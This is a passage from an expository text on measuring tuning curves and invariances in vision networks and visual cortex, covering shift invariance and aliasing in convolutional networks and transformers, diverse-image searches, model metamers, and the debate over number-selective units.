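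Translation invariance (TI) rose steeply with depth, far more than the fit to the curvature model did. Only the last four layers (the fifth convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers) had a median TI that roughly matched or exceeded the median for 39 V4 neurons. In the network with random weights, fully connected units very rarely reached the median TI of the corresponding trained layer.

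Some of the rise may come from the size of the shapes. A unit in the second layer has a receptive field at most 51 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel shape fills much of it and even a small shift changes which edges the unit receives. The monkey experiments used shapes scaled to each neuron's receptive field. Scaling them for AlexNet's layers too would show how much of the difference remains.

The best unit on both measures, in the second fully connected layer, had a TI of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.77 with the curvature model. Pospisil and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical best V4 neuron that has a TI of 0.97 and a correlation of 0.80. The two V4 values come from different neurons in different studies, so they don't show that any one neuron reaches both.

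The deep units also responded weakly to the shapes. Among the ten units per layer that best met both criteria, the best photograph produced on average four to five times the response of the best shape in the first two fully connected layers, and over eight times in the last. The gap is partly because the best photograph was chosen from 50,000 and the best shape from only 362. Even so, a high TI in these layers describes a preference within the lower part of a unit's response range, and that preference could change when texture and colour drive the unit more strongly.

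### Does convolution build the invariance in?

In comments published by *eLife*, the paper's reviewers found the network's tolerance to position unsurprising because convolutional networks are designed to have it. Pospisil and colleagues replied that single units became as tolerant as V4 neurons only after training, and that TI varied widely even between units in the same layer. They also distinguished TI from an earlier measure, based on how far a unit's preferred stimulus could move before the response fell. That measure describes the width of the receptive field, but a unit can respond over a wide area without keeping the same preference throughout, as Conv2-113 does.

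The reply is convincing about single units. Convolution makes a channel equivariant to shifts, but a single unit's response can change completely when a shape moves. Pooling, which in AlexNet keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, adds tolerance to small shifts. A fully connected unit has separate weights for every position, and nothing in the design makes those weights match.

The random network shows that architecture alone is not enough, but it can't show how much convolution helps once training begins. Measuring that would require a trained network without shared weights, such as Le and colleagues' network. Applying TI to its face unit would be informative.

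### Why a one-pixel shift can matter

Even a channel's equivariance is only approximate, because most convolutional networks discard some positions between layers to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) explains the effect by splitting max-pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum over a small window at every position, which preserves equivariance. The second, subsampling, breaks equivariance by keeping only some of those maxima.

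Max pooling that keeps the larger value in each successive pair turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal one place to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. No shift of the first output produces the second. This is aliasing, as with gratings too fine for the pixel grid, but it happens inside the network.

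Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, relate the problem to the width of a unit's tuning for position. If a detector fires only when its feature is exactly centred, and the network keeps every second position, a one-pixel shift can make the response vanish. A detector with broader tuning also responds at neighbouring positions, and if its responses vary smoothly enough with position, their sum over the kept positions stays the same when the image shifts.

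*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* proposes blurring before subsampling as a remedy, which broadens the tuning in this way. But a later nonlinearity can undo the benefit. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and subsampling a single spot gives 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same spot shifted by one place gives 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8. If the next step sets values below 5 to zero, the first sum becomes 0 and the second becomes 6.

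Azulay and Weiss then measured how often shifting a photograph by one pixel changed a network's top label. When they moved the edges of a crop by one pixel, the label changed for 5–14% of images in VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three common convolutional networks. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11–29%. Another network, InceptionResNetV2, reduces its position grid by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

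They also trained classifiers on intermediate layers and found that one-pixel shifts changed the classifiers' answers more often in deeper layers. This can be consistent with the rise in TI through AlexNet, because a unit's responses can jump when an image moves by one pixel while its preferences among shapes stay mostly the same over much larger shifts. The two measurements also used different networks and different kinds of image.

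The AlexNet data also show a trace of subsampling. In the fourth convolutional layer, the average correlation with the responses at the centre has small serrations eight pixels apart, which is the spacing of the second layer's units on the image. Moving the shapes in eight-pixel steps would have missed them. A sensible minimum is to use single-pixel steps across at least one full interval of the position grid.

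### Shifts in vision transformers

Transformers have this problem too, and Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, trace it to several parts of the design. Cutting an image into patches is a form of subsampling, and a shift smaller than a patch changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's absolute position, so even a shift by exactly one patch changes the input to the first layer. Standard attention and the nonlinearities cause further errors.

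Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolution, to reduce these effects. They tested it with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. The predicted label stayed the same after 84% of random whole-pixel shifts in the original small version, 91% in the original larger version, and about 99% in the modified versions. The modification increased the larger version's training time from 69 hours to 487.

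They also tried an earlier method, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), which adapts the grid of retained positions to each image. With this method the labels never changed under whole-pixel shifts, so a sweep in whole pixels would have given perfect scores, but half-pixel shifts changed the labels 12.5% of the time in the small version and 6% in the larger one.

Cyclic shifts are a special case. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture at one edge and new material enters at the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a crop within a larger photograph. They used the internal representation of a convolutional network built to withstand cyclic shifts to find which of 1,300 images from the same category was most similar to each test image. For about one test image in ten, at least one realistic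 one-pixel shift changed which image was most similar.

In their tests, how invariant DINOv2 appeared depended heavily on what was measured. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 2.4% of images and the most similar image for 15%. The worst one-pixel shift for each image changed the most similar image for 38%. This last test is strict, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two candidates that are almost equally similar. But the 2.4% is a poor guide to whether DINOv2's units are invariant, since a classifier can give the same label while many units change.

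In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the patch grid in four positions, either unshifted or shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically or in both directions. Realigning and averaging the outputs improved the labelling of individual pixels by about one percentage point, and raised DINOv2's accuracy at matching points between images from 24.4% to 28.2%. Measuring a transformer unit's tuning curve at the same four positions would show whether its preference depends on where the patch borders fall.

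Tolerance to shifts is also weak evidence of tolerance to other changes. *What DINO saw* (2026), a study of how patch position affects transformer features, transformed images, reversed the transformation in DINOv2's output, and used a fixed linear readout to label the objects. The labels' overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 for unchanged images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, but 0.476 after turning the image upside down and 0.456 after a 90° rotation. The drop shows that the features did not simply rotate with the image. The information may still have been present, since a readout trained on upright images could miss it.

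### Where a tested invariance breaks down

Combinations of stimulus properties are the easiest thing to leave out of a test of invariance. Suppose a unit responds equally to a small and a large circle at the centre of its receptive field, and equally to a small circle at the centre and near the edge. It may seem invariant to both size and position, but a large circle near the edge extends outside the receptive field and could produce a much weaker response. Similarly, the curve detectors seem insensitive to colour, but they may still be sensitive to pairs of contrasting colours.

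A network can process large grids of stimuli. Pospisil and colleagues' 362 shapes at 51 positions make 18,462 images, and showing each at five sizes would bring the total to 92,310. When more properties vary, testing a random sample of combinations is more practical. If the claim failed for at least 1% of all combinations, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. Finding rarer failures requires a larger sample or a targeted search.

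The range of shifts tested matters as much as the combinations. In Shifman and Weiss's worst-case test, allowing shifts of up to nine pixels instead of one raised the proportion of images for which DINOv2's most similar image changed from 38% to 73%. For the network built to withstand cyclic shifts, it rose from 10% to 45%. Shifts of one pixel and nine pixels could both be called "small", so a claim of robustness should state the maximum shift in pixels.

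A plain background can hide a failure because it adds nothing to the unit's input. If three shapes on black give a unit pre-activations of 5, 3 and 1, and a textured background lowers each by 4, the responses after a ReLU are 1, 0 and 0, and the unit no longer distinguishes the second shape from the third. A plain background also makes two different tests equivalent, since moving a white shape across a black image has the same effect as moving the whole image, provided the shape stays inside the frame. On a photograph, a unit could pass one test and fail the other, because moving the shape alone covers and uncovers parts of the scene, while moving the whole image keeps the shape and its surroundings together.

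Finally, a network may have learned an invariance only for images like those it trained on. Azulay and Weiss call this partial invariance, as opposed to full invariance, which holds for any pattern. They measured how typical each test photograph was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs, but almost never for the most typical. Photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels were also roughly three times as sensitive as those near the usual 220, which probably explains much of the instability they found when placing small photographs on a black background.

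Drawn shapes differ greatly from typical photographs, so they may make a unit look less invariant than it is on those photographs. They may also make it look more invariant, because they lack the clutter that could disturb its response. Repeating the test with photographs altered in the same way would show which error is present. Without that test, the claim should be limited to drawings.

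## Finding invariances that no chosen parameter describes

A sweep can only confirm an invariance that the experimenter has already thought of, because they have to choose which property to vary. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons* that finding invariances has depended heavily on intuition or luck. Hubel and Wiesel could find cells that tolerate shifts of an edge by moving an edge. They would probably have missed a cell that tolerates shifts of a particular texture in only half of its receptive field, because nobody would have thought to draw those stimuli.

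An optimizer can search for the invariance instead. It adjusts a set of images together so that they all activate the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. The unit responds strongly despite the differences among the finished images, and its response probably depends on the features they share.

### Optimizing a set of images

Cadena, Weis and colleagues developed this method in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) for units in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The variety term that the Clarity team added to its optimized images is a similar idea.

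Ordinary optimization can miss an invariance even when repeated from many random starting images. Suppose a complex cell gives more than 80% of its maximum response to every phase of a grating, but responds slightly more to one phase than to the rest. The search will tend to end at that phase wherever it starts. When Cadena and colleagues tried this on a model cell, four of six runs converged on the same image, which would have made the cell look like a simple cell.

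To prevent this, they maximize

Σ y(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j)

where y(x_i) is the unit's response to image x_i. The second term favours images to which a separate model of natural images gives a high probability P. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, so increasing it pushes the closest pair apart. All the images have the same overall energy. Cadena and colleagues repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ and keep the largest one at which the average response stays above a threshold, which is 90% of the maximum for network units.

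They use the smallest distance because the average can be high even when the images form clusters. For example, if four gratings differ only in phase, with two at 0° and two at 180°, the average pairwise difference is 120°. Four gratings spaced 90° apart have the same average, although they cover the phases much better. The smallest difference is 0° in the first case and 90° in the second.

In one early layer of VGG-19, the third term at least doubled the smallest distance for every unit and increased it up to a hundredfold for some, while the average response fell by no more than 10%. The distance increased much less for units in a copy of the network with random weights, so the tolerance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of its position, angle or background colour. Another needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field but tolerated changes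 in the shape's colour and size.

Cadena and colleagues then measured the first kind of tolerance by optimizing a texture larger than the receptive field so that crops from anywhere in it would activate the unit. The crops activated units like the grid detector about as strongly as the diverse images did, but were much less effective than those images for units like the circle detector. ResNet-50 had learned from the same photographs, but its early layers had hardly any units like the grid detector. An invariance found in one network may therefore be absent from another with similar accuracy.

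### A two-part receptive field in mouse visual cortex

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used diverse images to find an invariance that physiologists had not described. They recorded V1 neurons in awake mice viewing 5,100 photographs, then trained networks overnight to predict each neuron's responses. They used these networks, called digital twins, to compute images for each neuron, and tested the images on the same neurons the next day.

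For each neuron, they first computed a single optimized image, then added noise to 20 copies of it and adjusted them to minimize

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − r_i/r_max, 0) − λ min d(x_i, x_j)

where r_i is the predicted response to image i and r_max is the predicted response to the single optimized image. An image adds nothing to the first term once its response reaches 85% of r_max, so the optimizer can then concentrate on separating the images. Ding and colleagues kept the largest λ at which all 20 images stayed above 85%. Cadena and colleagues had applied their threshold to the average, which can hide a weak image.

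Errors in a digital twin could create false diversity, so the researchers tested the procedure on 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated complex cells. They generated noisy responses to 5,000 photographs and trained networks on those responses, as they had for real neurons. The simple cells' images were nearly identical, while the complex cells' images differed in phase, as expected.

Real neurons varied continuously between these extremes in how diverse their images were. Some neurons resembled simple cells, and a few resembled complex cells. For others, the images looked like different crops from one texture. Many neurons had a two-part receptive field, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite. One part required a fixed pattern, and the other responded well to many crops of a texture.

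Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the diverse images produced on average 75% of the response to the single optimized image, compared with the 85% the model predicted. Some shortfall is expected because an optimizer tends to find images whose responses the model overestimates. To check whether the average hid images that failed, the researchers tested 149 neurons with ten images each, showing every image 20 times. About 18% of the images produced responses significantly below the 85% level, and 3% did after correction for the number of tests. Ding and colleagues estimate that a typical image produced 64–73% of the response to the single optimized image, so the neurons tolerated the changes well but not completely.

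Control images showed that closeness to the optimized image did not explain the strong responses to the diverse images. Ding and colleagues made one set of controls by changing the optimized image in random directions and took another from natural photographs. Every control was closer to the optimized image in pixel distance than any diverse image was, yet the two sets produced only 55% and 63% of the response to the diverse images.

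The neuron under study responded similarly to the diverse images, but a classifier that used the activity of many V1 neurons could tell two of them apart with a median accuracy of 80%. V1 therefore contained information about the differences between the images, which is evidence against the possibility that mice could not see them.

Ding and colleagues also compared neurons' invariance with their connections, using MICrONS, a dataset that maps connections between recorded neurons. On their diversity scale, where simulated simple cells without noise score 0 and complex cells score 1, neurons scored on average 0.16 higher than the neurons that sent them signals. For pairs that ran close together but had no connection, the difference was 0.14. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells become invariant by combining less invariant inputs, but the effect is small and comes from only 19 sending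 neurons.

### From the images to a new stimulus family

A set of diverse images suggests an invariance, but someone still has to describe it and test the description. Ding and colleagues wrote theirs as a recipe:

image = m_V T + m_F M

Here M is the single optimized image and T is a texture optimized for the neuron. The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of M, and m_V fills the rest of the receptive field with a crop from T. Different crops produce as many new images as the experimenter wants.

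In the mice, these two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original diverse images, while images that filled the whole receptive field with texture produced only 31%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the two-part recipe, which copies part of the best image and lets the researchers choose the size of each part for each neuron. But the two-part images still worked well after Ding and colleagues excluded neurons whose images consisted mostly of the copied part. Two other recipes, one with a different texture in each part and one that blended M and T over the whole receptive field, also worked less well than the two-part recipe.

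The variable part usually preferred finer patterns than the fixed part, which suggested another stimulus family. Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings that either matched or differed in orientation, spatial frequency or both. The digital twins predicted that the best image for 99.1% of neurons would contain a boundary between different gratings. The gratings differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

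The 99.1% is less striking than it looks. Three of the four kinds of image had a boundary, so choosing at random would give about 75%. The researchers also tested these gratings only on the digital twins, not in the mice. Ding and colleagues note that the preference resembles that of the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Computing diverse images for those detectors would show whether they also tolerate shifts on the fine side but not on the coarse side.

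An experimenter can alternate between the two methods. For a two-part neuron, they could shift the pattern in one part in small steps while holding the other part still, then do the reverse. If the description is right, the tuning curve should be nearly flat for the variable part and peaked for the fixed part. If the curve for the variable part dropped at certain shifts, a new search starting from those images could show what the description leaves out.

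Experimenters can also sweep along an invariance that nobody has named. Baroni and colleagues train a small network to turn one or two numbers into an image that strongly activates the neuron, with nearby numbers producing similar images. Each number can then be the horizontal axis of a tuning curve. In *Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) argue that a finite set of images gives only isolated samples from such a continuous range, which makes it hard to compare neurons whose receptive fields differ in size, position or orientation.

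A continuous path also helps distinguish invariance from polysemanticity. If a unit has separate peaks for edges and honeycomb, its response will fall somewhere on any path between them, even though its diverse set could look like a single broad tolerance.

### Images that only the network treats as the same

The opposite approach starts with a natural image and looks for very different images that produce the same activity in the network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues call these images model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow.

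To make a metamer of a photograph x, Feather and colleagues start with random noise x′ and adjust its pixels to reduce

‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

where A is the activity of a whole layer. Because later layers receive only this activity, matching one layer also matches those that follow. The match is never exact, so the researchers kept only metamers that matched far better than random pairs of images and received the same label from the network as the original.

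Metamers must exist for many late layers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers, but the layer before ResNet-50's output has only 2,048, so many images must produce the same activity there. The important question is whether people also see these images as the same kind of thing.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten visual networks into 16 categories. The participants recognized most metamers from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for the latest layers, and many of those images looked like noise. Two networks that recognized spoken words gave similar results. Their late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people, although the networks still identified the words.

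These results matter for tuning curves because every unit in the matched layer responds almost identically to the metamer and the photograph, even if people can't recognize anything in the metamer.

Networks trained without labels had the same problem. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it, made metamers easier to recognize, but those from late layers were still harder to recognize than natural images. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet also helped, mainly in the middle layers.

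Other networks usually failed to recognize the metamers that people also failed to recognize. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network and not necessary for recognizing objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes them to the training data and the network's design, and describes other networks as being as suitable as people for judging metamers. Screening with networks would take much less effort, although networks with similar designs could share an invariance that people lack. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

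### How the search affects the answer

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) showed that adding a term to the search can reverse the conclusion. They generated images whose activity in a late layer matched that of a target photograph, then measured how often these images looked more like the target than like the noise the search started from. The table gives results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

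| Added term | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83% |
| Favours natural-looking images | 16% | 86% |
| Favours images unlike the target | 0% | 1% |

These scores come from an automated measure of visual similarity. The third search optimized a measure of the same kind, which partly explains its low scores. The automated measure can also differ greatly from human judgment. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with no added term, people chose the target 99.5% of the time, but the target was the closer match under the automated measure only 54% of the time. The 99.5% figure doesn't contradict Feather and colleagues, because an image can look more like a photograph of a dog than like random noise without being recognizable as a dog.

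The distance measure determines which invariances a search for diverse images can find. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept an output unit's response close to its maximum while differing as much as possible from the image optimized to excite that unit. When they measured the difference in pixels, the images varied mainly in brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle layer of ResNet-50, the images varied mostly in texture and colour, and when they measured it in a late layer, the images varied in viewpoint or the number of objects. Ding and colleagues held brightness and contrast constant, so their search could not have found tolerance to either.

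The meaning of "invariant" also depends on how far the response may fall. The images that Tausani and colleagues found by pixel distance lowered the response by an average of 34%, whereas Ding and colleagues set a limit of 15%. Both searches would miss an invariance of preference alone, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge may be more relevant in later visual areas.

The starting image seems to matter less. Nanda and colleagues found that it had little effect. Ding and colleagues got similar sets of images when they started from noise, used another distance measure or changed the digital twin's design. However, their similarity test was easy to pass, because the new images only had to resemble the neuron's original set more than they resembled images for other neurons. If a unit has several separate peaks, a search that starts at one could still miss the others.

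Searches on brains also depend on the accuracy of the digital twin. The median noise-corrected correlation between Ding and colleagues' predictions and the recorded responses was 0.71, and they computed images only for reliable, well-predicted neurons. Tausani and colleagues' search needs only responses, not gradients, so it could run on living neurons without a digital twin, but they have tested it only on artificial networks. *MAME* describes a similar way to search for metamers without access to human brains, using people's own judgments to guide the search.

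A search that finds no new invariances is particularly hard to interpret. Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicted the responses of monkey V1 neurons, found only simple and complex cells, and concluded that V1 neurons probably had no other major invariances. Ding and colleagues later found the two-part receptive fields in mice, using models that also had three convolutional layers. Monkeys may lack neurons with these receptive fields, or the monkey model may not have captured them.

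## Checking that the tuning is real and that the network uses it

A unit can have a smooth tuning curve, pass the shuffle test and keep its preference across several kinds of image even if training did not produce the tuning and the network does not use it. For several years, for example, researchers have disagreed about what the tuning curves of number-selective units in vision networks show.

### Number-selective units with and without training

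Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to classify photographs and then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. The images covered 16 different numbers of dots, with seven images of each number from each of three stimulus sets. In the first set, the dots were all about the same size. In the second, the total area and density of the dots stayed constant as their number changed. The third used mixed shapes and kept the outline around the whole group constant.

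To find number-selective units, Nasr and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ more between groups of images than chance would explain. A unit counted as selective if its response depended significantly on the number of dots (p < 0.01) but not on the stimulus set, and if the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) met these criteria. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. On a logarithmic scale, the tuning curves were roughly symmetrical and about equally wide, like those of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex.

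A group at KAIST, a Korean university, then found number-selective units in an untrained network. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the weights' values but destroys the patterns that training had produced. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), a summary of the full 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues, traces the tuning to earlier units whose responses only rise or only fall as dots are added.

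Such inputs can produce a peak. Suppose, for example, that one input equals the number of dots up to 10 and then stays at 10, while another starts at 19 for one dot and falls by one per dot until it reaches zero at 20 dots. A neuron that doubles the first input, adds the second and subtracts a threshold of 20 outputs 1 for one dot, 5 for five, 10 for ten, 5 for fifteen and 0 for twenty or more. It looks like a detector for ten dots, but nobody designed or trained it to be one. Among thousands of neurons with random weights, some will combine their inputs roughly this way.

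In three comparisons, number-selective units were more common before training than after it. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) reports that 12.8% of units were number-selective in a random version of the network, compared with the 9.6% that Nasr and colleagues had found in the trained version. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021), which used images of zero to four dots, reports 16.9% before training and 10.5% after. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.7% before training and 5.7% after in AlexNet.

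Training sharpened number tuning but wasn't needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues' index of selectivity rose from 0.57 to 0.95 with training. In Nasr and Nieder's untrained networks, the units tended to prefer the smallest or largest numbers, and their curves were much less consistent, with an average standard error of 0.35 before training and 0.04 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result can differ for other properties. Shape tuning in AlexNet, for example, was much rarer with random weights.

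A single random network is not enough for this comparison, because another draw of the weights may give a different result. Nasr and Nieder averaged over 100 draws, and Cho and colleagues used 20 untrained networks.

### Number, total area and edges

The KAIST group concluded that the untrained units represent number itself. Their evidence includes a task in which a readout used the units' responses to decide which of two images contained more dots. According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the readout succeeded even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer.

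A network that doesn't rely on total area could still rely on total edge length. If n round dots have a total area A, their edges have a total length of 2√(πnA). In Nasr and colleagues' second set, A is always 1,200 pixels, so the total edge length rises from about 120 pixels for one dot to 670 for thirty. The image with more dots can also have more edge even when its total area is smaller. Twenty dots with a total area of 900 pixels have 476 pixels of edge, while ten dots with a total area of 1,200 have 388. A network with many edge detectors could therefore pick the image with more dots without representing number separately.

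To keep the total edge length constant, the radius of each dot must be proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dots, so the total area shrinks as dots are added. The experimenter therefore needs many combinations of number, dot size and spacing, and must estimate how much each property contributes to the response. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) found that properties that usually vary with number affected the responses of both people and networks.

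Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly when tested on more realistic images. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, used photorealistic computer-generated scenes with different objects and backgrounds. The activity of networks trained to recognize objects contained information about number that remained consistent when the objects and backgrounds changed. Untrained networks failed to distinguish the numbers and seemed to represent simple statistics of the scene instead. The success of untrained networks with dots may therefore depend on how little else varies in those images.

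Cho and colleagues found a difference between trained and untrained AlexNet even with dots by using a harder task. When a readout had to pick the image with more dots, it was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one. In the harder task, the dots were black and white, and the readout had to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots. On trials where the correct image contained fewer white dots, accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network and 60.6% with the trained one.

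Accuracy on such conflict trials alone can be misleading. A version of AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on them, well above the network trained on photographs. But when the number of white dots pointed to the right answer, it scored only 52.3%, compared with 78.9% for the network trained on photographs. The noise-trained network's readout probably had a bias that helped on conflict trials, so studies need to report accuracy on both kinds of trial.

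Cho and colleagues also trained AlexNet on the usual photographs with shuffled category labels, as a control to separate useful learning from mere changes in the weights. Ordinary training made the directions in which activity varied with number and with proportion more distinct, but training with shuffled labels made them less distinct than in the untrained network, so seeing photographs was not enough to produce the effect.

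### Trying the method on a system with a known answer

An untrained network only shows whether tuning depends on training. To test whether a tuning curve is a good way to find out what a component does, an experimenter can apply the same method to a system that people already understand.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, measured tuning curves in a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The simulation reproduced the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors had strong tuning curves, even though the transistors carry out small steps of logic and arithmetic and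 none of them has the function of representing brightness.

This is a warning about interpreting tuning curves, but the experiments on image networks are somewhat different. As the games ran, brightness varied along with everything else the chip was doing, so a transistor's switching might have been related to brightness only indirectly. A sweep of drawn stimuli changes one property and holds others constant. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about their lesion experiments, which they think would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

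Better control would not fully solve the problem. An adder in the chip takes part in many calculations, so a tuning curve for any one of them would miss its general function. Polysemantic units pose the same difficulty.

Some researchers now also test their methods on systems whose properties are already known, as Ding and colleagues did with simulated cells and Strawa did with an artificial model. A useful test should include systems both with and without the property the method is meant to detect. If a method finds number detectors in a network built to measure edge length, it will probably find false ones elsewhere too.

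### Choosing units on one set of images and measuring them on another

The way an experimenter selects units can also create apparent tuning. Suppose thousands of units respond at random to 16 different numbers of dots. The experimenter groups them by the number that gave the largest response, rescales each unit's curve to run from 0 to 1, and averages the curves in each group. Every group's average curve will have a peak of 1 at its preferred number and an average of slightly less than 0.5 elsewhere. The peaks would disappear if the experimenter tested the same groups with new images.

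Nasr and colleagues used the same 336 images to select units and to plot their curves. The responses fell gradually on both sides of the peak, which selection alone doesn't explain, since independent random responses would drop abruptly. But images with similar numbers of dots also look similar, so even arbitrary responses may vary smoothly with number. Their matching task provides better evidence. They trained a small network to judge from the selected units' responses whether two images had the same number of dots, and it was right 81% of the time on new images.

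Zhang and Wu argued that 336 images were far too few for a network with 37,632 units. When they repeated the selection with more images, the share of selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2% at 20 images per combination of number and stimulus set, and to zero at 80. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network. They concluded that the number-selective units had been a statistical mistake.

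The fall is important, but that explanation is doubtful. Testing more units increases the number of false positives, not the proportion. If no unit's response depended on number or stimulus set, about 1% of units, or 370, would pass the test by chance. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. The false positive rate might be higher than 1% because many units output zero for most images, which violates the test's assumptions. But a real effect of number should become easier to detect with more images.

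The other half of the selection rule is a more likely cause. It requires the stimulus set to have no significant effect, and with enough images, even a tiny effect becomes significant. Suppose one set raises a unit's average response by a tenth of the standard deviation between images, another lowers it by the same amount, and the third leaves it unchanged. With seven images per combination, the test would detect this effect about 10% of the time, so the unit would usually pass. With 80, the test would detect it about 98% of the time, and the same unit would almost always fail.

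Zhang and Wu therefore showed that the units are not strictly invariant to stimulus set, which is weaker than showing that they are not tuned to number. A better rule would limit the size of the unwanted effect, for example by requiring number to explain ten times as much of the variation as the stimulus set does. Collecting more data would not in itself make this rule harder to pass.

Units can pass the original rule even with many images. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to classify the number of dots, about 60% of its units were still selective with 100 images per combination. But increasing the variation in object size by 50% reduced the network's accuracy from 95.6% to 64.2%, so even a network trained on number relied partly on the range of sizes in its training images.

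In another experiment, the proportion of selective units was a poor guide to a network's ability to judge number. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) used 16,000 test images of everyday objects and a rule similar to Nasr and colleagues' in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*. They found 147 selective units (0.39%) in a network trained to recognize objects and only 19 (0.05%) in one trained to classify number, yet the second network was much better at judging number. It probably represents number in patterns spread over many units that don't pass the rule individually.

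Selected units should also be tested on a different kind of image. Brandes and colleagues describe such a test by Chapalain and colleagues, in which units chosen for their number selectivity on dot images performed no better than chance on realistic images. Testing the units on held-out dot images would not have revealed this failure. The most useful result to report is how many units keep their preferred number on the new images and how many would do so by chance.

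### Reading the weights and rebuilding the unit

Even if a preference holds up on new images, the tuning curve doesn't show how the unit produces it. In an artificial network, the experimenter can look for the mechanism in the weights. For a unit beyond the first layer, this requires knowing what the earlier units respond to, because a large weight from a unit whose tuning is unknown explains little.

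An experimenter can also use a neuron's weights to predict its responses to stimuli not yet shown. For example, a curve detector might have five inputs, each from a line detector at a particular place and angle. Three lie along an upward-bending arc and have weights of 1. The other two match the ends of an arc that bends the opposite way and have weights of −1. The two arcs share a middle segment. The preferred curve then gives a pre-activation of 3, a short straight line through the middle gives 1, and a curve that bends the opposite way gives 1 − 2 = −1. We would therefore expect a weak response to lines and suppression by opposing curves. The Clarity team observed both in InceptionV1.

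The real circuit has many more inputs, some of which are hard to interpret. *Curve Circuits* traced how InceptionV1's curve detectors are built up from simpler detectors of edges and lines, and then tested the explanation by building a network with weights set by hand. The researchers chose the weights using the main ideas they had found in the learned network. They showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the hand-written curve neurons responded much as the learned ones did.

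Rebuilding a unit is a demanding test because it requires specific weights, which a vague description such as "combines lines into curves" doesn't provide. A mistake in the description should appear as a difference between the tuning curves of the original and rebuilt units. If the curves match, the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce the tuning. A match is also some evidence that the learned network works this way, since the researchers derived the mechanism from its weights and not just from its responses.

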